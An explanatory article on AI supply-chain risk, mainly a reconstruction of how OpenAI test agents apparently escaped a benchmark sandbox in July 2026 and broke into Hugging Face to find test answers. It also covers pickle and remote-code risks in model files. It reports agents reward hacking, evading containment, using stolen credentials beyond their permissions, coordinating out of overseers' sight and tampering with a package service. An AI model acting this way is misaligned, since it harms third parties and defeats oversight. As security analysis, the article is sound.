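# Security incidents at third-party model-hosting platforms and supply-chain risk to AI labs

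## What model-hosting platforms do and how AI labs depend on them

A model-hosting platform is an online service where people store, share and run AI models, along with the datasets used to train and test them. The largest is Hugging Face, which three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016. AI labs, the companies and research groups that build models, use these platforms roughly as software firms use code-sharing sites. They publish finished work, download other people's work, and store some files that outsiders should not see.

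A model-hosting platform that a lab uses is part of the lab's supply chain, which includes everything the lab's work relies on that other people make or run, from models and data to software packages and hosting services. A lab that guards its own servers well can still be harmed by a supplier's poor security. A lab can also harm a supplier. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

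### What a platform stores

Files on Hugging Face are mostly stored in repositories, which are folders that keep a record of each change using Git, the version-control program that most software developers use. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* ("the Hub" is the company's name for the platform) describes three kinds of repository. A model repository holds a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), settings and a description. A dataset repository holds examples such as text, images or audio. A Space holds a small application, usually a demonstration of a model, that visitors open in a web browser.

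Hugging Face's version history is useful for security because someone who suspects that a file has changed can compare it with an earlier version or keep using that version. The platform also offers Storage Buckets, which are designed for large files and keep no version history. If someone overwrites a file in a bucket, the bucket has no earlier version to compare it with.

Owners decide who can see a repository. Anyone can download from a public one, and only the owner and invited colleagues can open a private one. Anyone can see the page of a gated repository, but a user can download the files only after the owner or an automatic rule grants access, typically once the user has accepted a licence. Meta has released its Llama models this way. Once a user has downloaded the files, the platform's settings have no effect on that copy.

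Labs generally use organisation accounts, which let several employees manage the same repositories with different permissions. The account's name is the first half of every repository's address. In "zai-org/GLM-5.2", for instance, "zai-org" is the account of the Chinese lab Z.ai and "GLM-5.2" is one of its models. Users place a good deal of trust in the account name because it is the most visible sign of where a model came from, but often they don't check it again after first use. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a client library that lets programs download and upload files automatically, so a developer who has typed a repository's name into a script may never visit its page again.

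### What a platform runs

Besides storing files, model-hosting platforms run programs written by strangers and open files uploaded by strangers on their own machines, so their security differs from that of a service that only stores files.

Hugging Face's Spaces service lets users run almost any program on the platform by bundling it with everything it needs in a Docker container. For programs that need a graphics processor, the chip on which most AI models run, the platform's ZeroGPU service assigns Nvidia hardware to each program only while it is needed, so many users' programs take turns on the same hardware.

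When someone uploads a dataset, the platform opens it to show visitors a preview of the first rows on a web page. A worker, which is a server process that handles tasks automatically, generates the preview. The platform's own machine therefore reads a stranger's file before anyone has inspected it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face traced the start of the July intrusion to a worker that processed datasets.

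Platforms also offer hosted inference. Inference means running a trained model, and when it is hosted, the user sends a question to a model on someone else's servers and gets the answer back. The user downloads nothing, which removes the danger of opening a harmful file, but whatever the user types passes through machines that the user does not control.

All these services put many customers' code and data on the same infrastructure. Tenant isolation is the separation that keeps one customer's code and data away from other customers and from the platform itself. If that isolation is weak, a customer with good security practices can still have its code or data stolen.

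Programs connect to each other using secrets, which are tokens, passwords or keys that outsiders must not see. The most important kind on model-hosting platforms is the access token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it act as an account, within the permissions the token carries. Depending on those permissions, the holder may be able to read private repositories or replace the files in them. Platforms generally require no other proof of identity, so they can't easily distinguish a thief who has the token from its owner. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens as a precaution.

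### Size and alternatives

Nvidia, the chipmaker that has agreed to buy Hugging Face, said in September 2026 that more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators use the platform. They share more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and more than 200,000 companies use the service. As the buyer, Nvidia has some interest in reporting large numbers. SiliconANGLE reported more than 13 million developers before the deal was agreed, and the difference may come from an older count or a narrower definition of developer. On either figure, a fault at Hugging Face could affect a large part of the field.

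Several other services do parts of the same work. Google's Kaggle grew out of data-science competitions and hosts datasets and models. ModelScope, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a comparable hub in China. Replicate mainly runs models for customers who call them over the internet. NGC is Nvidia's catalogue of models and packaged software. OpenRouter gives developers a single interface to hosted versions of more than 400 models, and the payments company Stripe bought it in 2026 for a reported $7.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

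A lab can copy its public files to any of these platforms in an afternoon. Moving its users is harder, because their scripts and instructions refer to addresses on Hugging Face.

### Three kinds of dependence

AI labs publish models and datasets on hosting platforms. Nvidia, for example, says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets. Labs rely on the platform to deliver their files exactly as uploaded and to keep others out of their accounts. If either safeguard fails, users can receive files under a lab's name that the lab did not make.

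Labs also download models from hosting platforms and build on them. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a set of small reasoning models that it had built by further training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which Alibaba and Meta distribute through Hugging Face. This practice is common and saves a great deal of money, but any fault in the original weights could pass into the new model and reach people who have never heard of the original. Datasets and the software packages that load them are shared and reused in the same way.

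Third, AI labs depend on hosting platforms to keep material private. GAIA, a test of AI assistants published in 2023 by researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project, has 466 questions. The researchers withheld the answers to 300 of them and used those answers to score entries on a public leaderboard at Hugging Face. Such a test is useful only while the answers stay hidden, because a developer who has them can train a model to repeat them. Unreleased weights and customers' data need the same protection. In July 2026 the intruders reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets, and on July 16 the company was still assessing whether they had touched any partner or customer data.

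A lab that only downloads files from a platform can largely protect itself by checking them and opening them on an isolated machine. But a lab that stores private test answers on the platform relies on the platform's engineers for much of its protection, and has few ways to check their work.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion to share awards for employees who stay, according to the regulatory filing that Fox Business summarised in *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*.

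Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that the deal still needed regulators' clearance. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had championed the purchase, left his post on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said the changes had not stopped the deal.

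NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that two people familiar with the matter spoke to Reuters in October. They said US Justice Department antitrust officials had asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI". The officials also asked how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals. The department routinely asks such questions about large mergers, and they may not lead to any action.

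Until the deal closes, Hugging Face remains a separate company whose investors include Nvidia's competitors Intel and AMD. Afterwards, the dominant seller of AI chips would own the main platform for sharing open models. Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia chips to use it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) cites sceptics on social media who object that Nvidia could keep the platform open to all and still make models on it run fastest on Nvidia hardware.

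Access to information seems the more important issue for a lab's security. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, pointed out in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) that the platform's owner will see which models are trending and which datasets customers download, weeks before the news reaches the press. Some of those customers, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, are developing chips that compete with Nvidia's. In his announcement, Huang made promises about hardware and openness but none about usage records or private repositories. Competitors might want such promises in writing even if they don't suspect Nvidia of planning to read their files.

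There is also a fairly strong case for Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which could well improve the platform's security. Hugging Face had suffered a serious intrusion two months earlier, and Nvidia could provide money and staff. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Axios that Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets" to grow, and Nvidia says its engineers can improve the platform's reliability and safety.

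The filing also warns that government restrictions on Chinese models could materially harm Hugging Face's business, since the platform hosts models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others. Such restrictions could also cause a lab that builds on those models to suddenly lose its usual source for them, even without an attack.

### Incidents, demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities

Writing about this subject often confuses things that happened with things that could happen. Suppose a researcher notices that a dataset of a certain form makes a platform's worker run code hidden inside it. Once she tells the platform, the weakness is a reported vulnerability, whether or not anyone has ever exploited it. If she then shows that the hidden code runs, using her own account and harmless test files, she has given a demonstration. An incident occurs when someone else, without permission, uses the weakness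 to access the platform's systems or other customers' files.

An event is a security incident if the platform did not permit it, whatever the motive. Fortune (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own account, its models were behind the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack counts as an incident because Hugging Face had not agreed to it, even though no human criminal directed the models.

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible under the researcher's conditions, but not how often attackers try it. The number of reported vulnerabilities depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. Incidents are the best evidence of real harm, but the public record of them is surely incomplete, because some victims never notice and others don't disclose what happened. Even a frank disclosure needs close reading. Hugging Face wrote in July that it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public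 models, datasets and Spaces, but it made the stronger claim that its published software packages and container images were "verified clean".

Security specialists classify harm by which of three properties it damages: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read restricted information), integrity (nobody has changed files or systems without authority), and availability (the service works when people need it). The table applies these terms to the main kinds of exposure.

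| Kind of exposure | What goes wrong | Who is harmed | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful files | A model or dataset runs hidden code when someone opens it | The lab or user who downloaded it | Confidentiality and integrity; availability if the code deletes or locks files |
| Weak platform services | An upload or a Space gets past tenant isolation | The platform and its other customers | Confidentiality and integrity; availability if the platform must shut services down |
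| Leaked tokens | An outsider acts as the account's owner | The owner; with write permission, also everyone who downloads from the account | Confidentiality with read permission; integrity and availability as well with write permission |
| False names or altered weights | A user fetches an imitation, or a model that someone has changed | The user, the user's own customers, and the lab whose name the imitator borrowed | Mainly integrity |
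| Weak controls inside the lab | Unchecked files get in, or the lab's own programs and test agents get out | The lab, and outsiders such as Hugging Face in July 2026 | Confidentiality and integrity, at the lab or at the outsider; availability if either must halt work |

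## How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and reached its production systems, the machines that run the live platform. An AI agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and reacting to the results. These agents were taking a test of hacking ability and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it.

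Most public knowledge of the intrusion comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on July 27, is the longest account from the victim's side. The security writer Schneier (2026) reproduced its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Hugging Face worked from its own records and from logs retrieved from a server the agents had been using, while OpenAI had the records of its test runs. Hugging Face had some reason to play down the damage, and OpenAI had some reason to present the intrusion as an accident. Their accounts agree on the main steps, but not on every detail.

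### The test and the two models

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test on its own machines, without the involvement of ExploitGym's maintainers. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing risky cybersecurity work. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet.

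The agents ran on two models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI has not named and never intended to release. OpenAI says that this model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that only a few staff used it, and that it was trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part, and the version in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial one.

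ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 for which no model has produced a correct answer in OpenAI's tests. The benchmark's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the episode. OpenAI also found that agents with more time to work on a task were more likely to start probing the sandbox. Agents that had been trained not to give up tended to look for another way to get the answer when they faced an impossible problem.

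AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing the task as its designers meant. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had been doing similar things for some time without being stopped. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward, which made the behaviour more likely in future.

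OpenAI and Hugging Face both explain the intrusion as a search for ExploitGym's answers. Hugging Face was a sensible place to look, since researchers keep many benchmarks there. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face calls the entire intrusion, from the agent's point of view, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately, but they began leaving messages for each other on an internal service. A password that one agent found could then help hundreds of others. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated this way. The figure comes from researchers at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, who spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

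### Earlier activity in May

OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts two months earlier, during work unrelated to hacking tests. On May 13, an agent in a training run could not get a protein database file it needed. After several searches failed, it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked for the file there with a user's access token that was already exposed online.

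On May 26 other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. They then built a Space as a relay to fetch web pages for them. OpenAI lists a Google search for a missing file as the relay's first use. Within the same hour or so, agents requested access to two gated benchmark datasets and set up a second relay from another user's account.

None of the steps on May 26 required a flaw in Hugging Face's software, because the tokens were valid and Spaces are designed to run users' programs.

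OpenAI says the May 26 activity took place in an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion. The two may still be loosely linked. OpenAI says the research model was in training during a period when agents had improvised a message board and internet access, and it found that training reinforced this kind of behaviour.

An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, has since suggested that the May activity went further than OpenAI's report describes. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes his evidence that the agents had taken over two users' accounts. He said the agents used these accounts from May 13 to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought this resembled an attempt to map or test the company's network,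 though they had no evidence that it led to a breach. Two outside experts agreed that the activity was consistent with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event and had privately told Hugging Face about the researcher's findings.

If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, the agents were testing odd files on Hugging Face's servers eight weeks before they used such a file to break in. That would make the May episode much more serious than a misused token, but the evidence is weaker than for July, and Hugging Face did not comment on it.

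### Leaving the sandbox and entering Hugging Face

On July 8 and 9, agents left the test environment through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

The agents soon gained a base outside OpenAI by taking control of a public code-testing application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They worked from there for the rest of the campaign. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face places the first recovered command with full administrative control on this outside machine at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's first confirmed entry for that level of control in the application is at 11:34, more than seven hours later. The discrepancy doesn't change the overall account of the attack.

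On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, where anyone could have found them. The agent checked that the tokens carried write permission and passed them to the other agents. The agents could then upload or replace files under those users' names.

So far the agents had only the access of ordinary users. To get further, they exploited the worker that opens uploaded datasets to create previews. At 04:35 UTC on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset crafted so that the worker would read files from its own machine instead of examples from the dataset. Three minutes later, a worker opened it and returned its own settings, including secrets that it used to reach other parts of Hugging Face. Less than half an hour later, the stolen secrets were on the agents' message board. At this point the agents had not run any code on Hugging Face's machines.

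Later that day, the agents exploited a flaw in how the worker handled templates. A template is a piece of text with blanks for a program to fill in. If the program treats the contents of a blank as instructions, someone who writes the template can make the program run code. One agent confirmed the flaw without using it to run a system command. At 16:07 UTC, about eleven and a half hours after the first secrets leaked, another agent used it to run a command on a production worker. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of its agents running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

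The agents then installed a small control program on the workers they had entered. The program read instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face and wrote its results there, so the agents never had to connect to the workers directly. The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers. Hugging Face has since closed both routes into the workers.

### The credentials that opened several clusters

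Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across groups of machines called clusters. A credential in such a system should carry only the permissions its job requires, which can limit what an intruder can reach from one worker. This worked as intended in one instance, when a GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary credential for the machine it had entered. The agent could read information about that machine and its own worker, but the system refused its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets.

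Other credentials were much less restricted. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an IT company's article on the July 27 report, explains that one stolen system credential gave administrative access to several internal clusters. The credential belonged to a shared connection tool, and Hugging Face had mistakenly set up the tool's account in a group with full administrative rights. An attacker who had this credential did not need to exploit another software flaw.

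OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's timings, the agents had the decisive credential at 22:43 UTC on July 11, less than seven hours after the first command. The companies probably measured to different endpoints. OpenAI's figure extends to the early hours of July 12, when the agents showed that they could also create programs with deep access to the underlying machines.

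The agents gained further access with two more credentials. One was a signing key, which let them make internal tokens that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine. On July 12 they used such a token to download a private 731 MB file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. The other credential was a key to the company's VPN (virtual private network), the protected network that connects its staff and machines. That evening the agents enrolled the Modal customer's application in the VPN as one of Hugging Face's own devices, which gave them access to the company's private source code.

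The agents began copying the code shortly before 01:00 UTC on July 13 and downloaded four private repositories in all. Hugging Face cut off their network access later that day. The agents' last action that Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 UTC.

noze argues that the intrusion became serious because of identities rather than code. The shared connection tool, the readable signing key and the VPN key were all ordinary configuration mistakes, of a sort that many companies have somewhere. I think this is largely right about the later stages, although the agents still needed software flaws to leave OpenAI and to get into the workers.

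A copy of the CyberGym file had reached OpenAI's test environment by 17:28 UTC on July 12, hours before the VPN enrolment and the theft of the source code. As Shivam points out in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the agents did not stop once they had the files they wanted. A likely explanation is that many agents were working on separate tasks, and nothing made the rest stop when one of them found something useful. Cheating may well have been the motive throughout, even though the intrusion went beyond taking test answers.

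### How large the attack was

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, which it usually rounds to 17,600, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. noze gives the daily totals.

| Date (UTC) | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---:|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and building a base outside it |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Entering workers and taking control of clusters |
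| July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and reaching source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

The agents averaged about one recovered action every eleven seconds throughout July 11, a pace that a team of people could hardly have kept up over a weekend.

The total of 17,600 actions covers only those that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher. Fortune (2026) reported that most of these actions failed. Some were commands that only simulated a change. The total therefore reflects how much the agents tried, but it is a poor measure of the damage they did. The failures still mattered, because an agent can discard a hundred useless approaches with little effort and carry on with the one that works.

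Hugging Face later corrected its wording about the length of the attack, as Dubach notes. The whole recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half. The shorter period, which began on July 11, is the relevant one for customers who want to know when their files were at risk.

### What the agents reached

By July 27 Hugging Face had finished checking whether the agents had touched customers' data. In the summary Schneier quotes, the company wrote that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were technical details of searches on the dataset service. No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

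OpenAI's report is more detailed and makes the intrusion look larger. Besides the 731 MB file, it lists a 16 MB private CyberGym archive, a small number of rows from a private dataset and ten protected rows from a model-evaluation dataset. All of this could belong to the five datasets Hugging Face listed, but OpenAI doesn't match each item to a named dataset, so outsiders can't easily check that the two lists agree.

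The bigger difference is in what the agents took from Hugging Face itself. In July the company reported unauthorised access to "several credentials used by our services". OpenAI's record for July 12 alone includes passwords for production databases, tokens for the company's internal messaging platform, a key to its code repositories, a key to a cloud account and dozens of keys to other companies' services. The agents also took the four private code repositories. The statement about five datasets is consistent with this because it covered only customer content, but Dubach is right that the intrusion reached farther than those datasets.

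OpenAI and Hugging Face also appear to conflict over how much data the agents took, but their statements concern different systems and can both be true. OpenAI's list of events mentions "large-scale exfiltration" from Hugging Face's cloud environment, including the full history of an internal Hugging Face repository. According to noze, Hugging Face said that network records ruled out bulk copying from the database behind its dataset service, which the agents had read but not changed.

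The agents also used public repositories on Hugging Face to store and pass on results, so anyone could download some of the stolen material. For a victim, this may be worse than a theft in which the thief keeps the material private. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a company that monitors such leaks, describes two of these repositories, with uploads spanning less than nine hours of July 11 and 12. The company's automatic systems listed 544 objects in them and copied 510, including stolen files whose contents were largely intact. The company was also advertising its monitoring, but its account fits OpenAI's description of agents placing private data in public repositories.

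It also affects how to interpret Hugging Face's assurance about public datasets. The agents put files in public repositories, so the assurance must mean only that they did not alter other people's published work.

The evidence that damage to customers was limited seems fairly good, but it comes mainly from the two companies involved. noze observed in July that no independent forensic firm had publicly confirmed Hugging Face's inventory of the damage. OpenAI's later report strengthens the evidence because it drew on different records and gave a broadly similar account. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate the report's key findings. The METR and Redwood researchers were studying why the agents behaved as they did, not what Hugging Face lost.

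### Others drawn into the attack

The Modal customer had put its CyberGym application on the internet without requiring a login. The agents exploited the application and gained full control of its container, the sealed-off portion of a machine in which it ran. They got no further into Modal, which has said its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". Modal's tenant isolation seems to have worked, since one customer's mistake did not expose the others. It did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents needed only a container with an internet connection as a base.

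OpenAI's report identifies another service only as "Organization 1", which stores software packages and similar files for its users. The agents found one user's login details in an archive of a public text-sharing site. Between July 9 and July 13, they used that account to hold stolen credentials, responses from other services and files for further attacks, including some on OpenAI's own systems. A GPT-5.6 agent also added a new label to an existing repository in the account. OpenAI found no evidence that the activity affected the service beyond this account.

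The agents happened to find the 14 Hugging Face tokens, which had been exposed before July. The tokens' owners did nothing that month to become involved.

CyberGym's answers may no longer be secret, because copies of its private test file passed through a cloud container, a public dataset and a lab's own test environment. Replacing the test is harder than replacing a token. Writing new tasks takes skilled work, and results from before and after the change will be hard to compare.

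### Write access to source code

The most worrying part of the intrusion for other labs happened on July 13, when an agent used a stolen key to change a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and open a draft pull request, which is a proposal to change a program. Engineers normally review a pull request before merging it into the main version. This one was closed and the agent's working copy deleted without a merge, a release or any change to the live platform.

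Opening the draft did, however, start an automatic test at Hugging Face, of the kind many software companies run on proposed changes before anyone approves them. The test ran code that sent a signal out over the network, which showed that the agent could run code in the company's testing system without getting anything merged.

The two accounts also differ on whether the agents made changes. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had write access, according to noze, but its review found no unauthorised changes, branches (separate working copies of the code) or alterations to its automatic tests. OpenAI describes both a change and a branch. Hugging Face may have been reporting on what remained in its repositories after the deletion. If so, the accounts are compatible, though they give different impressions of how far the agents went.

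The evidence about finished software is stronger. Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with their expected digests, short fingerprints that change if a file changes, and they matched. An altered package would have failed this check unless the agents had also altered the list of expected digests. The company's later summary went further than Hugging Face's first disclosure and called public models and datasets unaffected.

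If Hugging Face had merged a malicious change to the code that delivers files, the platform could have sent some users different weights from the ones a lab had uploaded, while the lab's page looked unchanged. A lab that had recorded the original file's fingerprint would notice the difference, but one whose scripts download models by name probably wouldn't, and it might train a new model on top of the altered one. The same access could have let an attacker copy private repositories, including unreleased weights and hidden test answers.

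A malicious change to the software Hugging Face publishes could have been worse. Labs install its client library on their own machines, which often hold tokens and training data. Harmful code in a new release would run there with the library's permissions. A lab could be compromised just by installing a routine update from a supplier it trusted, even if it never opened a suspicious model.

A lasting backdoor in Hugging Face's software would reach labs only if the company released it and labs installed it before anyone noticed, and a change usually has to get past a reviewer first. The repositories that the agents copied were private, and access to these doesn't necessarily include permission to publish a package. It is also hard to see how such a backdoor would have helped the agents pass a test.

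That last point is only partly reassuring, because during the same week agents replaced a trusted file in OpenAI's own package service with one they controlled. They expected the change to help them complete a task. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute. Still, the agents were evidently willing to tamper with software that others relied on when it helped them with the test, and a human attacker with the same access to Hugging Face would have had many more reasons to try.

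## Model files that run code when loaded

Some model files contain code as well as numbers, and the program that opens such a file runs the code. Harmful model files usually target the people who download them, whereas OpenAI's agents used crafted datasets against Hugging Face's own machines in July 2026.

### How loading a pickle file runs code

A model in use is stored in a computer's memory as a collection of Python objects, such as tables of weights and lists of settings. To share the model, a developer must save those objects to a file, and the recipient's computer must rebuild them from it. Pickle is Python's built-in format for this.

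*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) describes a pickle file as a small program. Python rebuilds the saved objects by following the file's short instructions in order. Most instructions do routine things like creating a number or adding an item to a list, but a few name a function and make Python run it.

There are good reasons for this. Suppose a developer's model keeps its weights in a separate file called "weights.bin". When she saves the model, the pickle file records the name of a function that reads weights, along with the name of the file to read. When someone else loads the model:

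1. Python reads the function's name in the pickle file and fetches that function from the developer's library.
2. Python reads the text "weights.bin".
3. Python runs the function on that text.
4. The function opens the file and returns the weights, and Python puts them into the rebuilt model.

The function ran before the user had asked the model to do anything, because running it was part of rebuilding the model. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models. If someone edits the pickle file to name Python's print function and the word "hello", loading the file will print "hello". A function that deletes files or sends them to a stranger would run in the same way. The user might not notice, because the rest of the file can still produce a working model.

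### Why developers adopted pickle, and how common it still is

Pickle comes with Python and can save almost any Python object without the developer having to describe its structure. That suits researchers, who often change a model's design and don't want to write a new file specification each time. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for developing models, built its standard save function on pickle. People have warned publicly about the danger since at least 2011, but it probably seemed remote when most researchers only opened files from colleagues, before public platforms made it normal to open files from strangers.

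Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and descriptions, in September 2022. Pickle was still common in March 2025, when Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. About 21% offered their models only as pickle files. Repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, but most came from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle version.

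Developers seem to be choosing pickle much less often for new models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because Kellas and colleagues included old repositories that people still download. They also identified pickle files by their extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues tested the doubtful ones and ruled out 580. The most popular pickle model in the newer sample, from OpenAI, still had 7.2 million downloads a month.

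### Custom code, dataset scripts and configuration files

A model can also come with ordinary Python files. If a researcher invents a new kind of layer, she includes the code for it because other people's software can't run the layer from the weights alone. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to load models, is meant to run that code only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". The library then downloads the files and runs them with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

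*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) and in 4.65% of ModelScope repositories. These shares are small, but they include prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, and nearly two-thirds of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for generating text. Safetensors doesn't protect against harmful custom code, because a repository can hold safe weights next to a harmful Python file.

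Siddiq and colleagues found little sign that people were using custom code for attacks. They searched the repositories for known malware patterns, and most of the matches were harmless, such as unusual file formats. They also found plenty of careless programming, most of it minor.

A bigger concern may be that users don't understand what they are agreeing to. In about 600 developer discussions, the researchers repeatedly found people who thought the option only let the library read a model's description. Unless a user requests an exact version of the repository, turning on the option also accepts any code the owner adds later.

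Datasets used to carry the same risk. An owner could include a loading script, a Python program that fetched and arranged the examples, and Hugging Face's datasets library would run it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, notes that the library dropped its "trust_remote_code" option in version 4.0.0, released in July 2025. Removing the option is safer than warning people about it, because nobody can switch it on by mistake. But the change doesn't protect people who still use older versions, and a year later OpenAI's agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker through a dataset's template.

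Configuration files can be dangerous, although they look safer than scripts because they are supposed to contain only settings. If the loading program fetches code named in a setting, whoever writes the configuration file can choose that code. Templates carry a similar risk.

Rankiteo, a company that rates businesses' cyber risk, describes a flaw of this kind in the Transformers library (CVE-2026-4372). A malicious configuration file could run code even when the user had left "trust_remote_code" off. This is worrying because leaving it off is the standard advice. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw. Rankiteo lists it as an incident but doesn't name any victims, so it is better described as a reported vulnerability.

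Some other model formats include operations that can read or write files during normal use. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that use these operations in TensorFlow, Google's framework for building models. In 2025, Kellas and colleagues knew of no real-world attacks that had used them.

### What a lab's research machine exposes

Code hidden in a model file can do anything that the person or program loading the file is allowed to do. On a researcher's machine, that often includes reading the lab's unreleased weights and its training data, which may contain private or licensed material. The code may also be able to change the weights or the data. An intruder who altered training data could affect a model that the lab released months later.

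Cloud keys may be the most urgent loss. The code can send out a key in a fraction of a second, while a large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and copying that much data out of a company takes time and may attract attention. Depending on the key's permissions, the thief could then open the lab's cloud storage from somewhere else or rent expensive computers at the lab's expense. Wiping the infected machine wouldn't stop this, because the key works until someone cancels it.

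The risk depends on how the lab has set up the machine that loads the file. Hidden code can steal very little from an isolated machine with no keys or private files.

### Malicious models found on Hugging Face

In early 2024 the security company JFrog scanned PyTorch and TensorFlow Keras models on Hugging Face and reported about 100 malicious ones in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. JFrog sells security scanning, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) quotes JFrog as saying the count excluded false positives.

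Hugging Face's own checks had missed all of the roughly 100 models, but JFrog told Ars Technica that only 10 of them were "truly malicious" (*Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, 2024). Most of the others seemed to be harmless proofs of concept, which researchers or curious users had uploaded to see whether hidden code would run. These aren't false positives in the usual sense, because the files do contain hidden code.

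In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs, which also sells scanning products, reported two more models on Hugging Face. Their pickle files contained code that connected to an outside machine and let someone there control the user's computer. The files were packaged in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner didn't flag them.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports the largest recent search for malicious models, carried out by academic and non-profit researchers. They built a tool called ModelShield that loads and runs each model in a controlled environment and records what it does to the computer. They tested 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Of the 105,000 on Hugging Face, 41 were malicious, or about one in 2,600. The researchers kept scanning Hugging Face until August 19 and found 105 more malicious models.

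Ali and Case found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, the tool should have found about 12 on ModelScope and 4 on Kaggle, so the difference is probably real. Ali and Case say that attackers and security researchers target Hugging Face most often.

As in 2024, only a few of the models were clearly made to hurt someone. Ali and Case identify four as real-world malware, two in the original scan and two afterwards:

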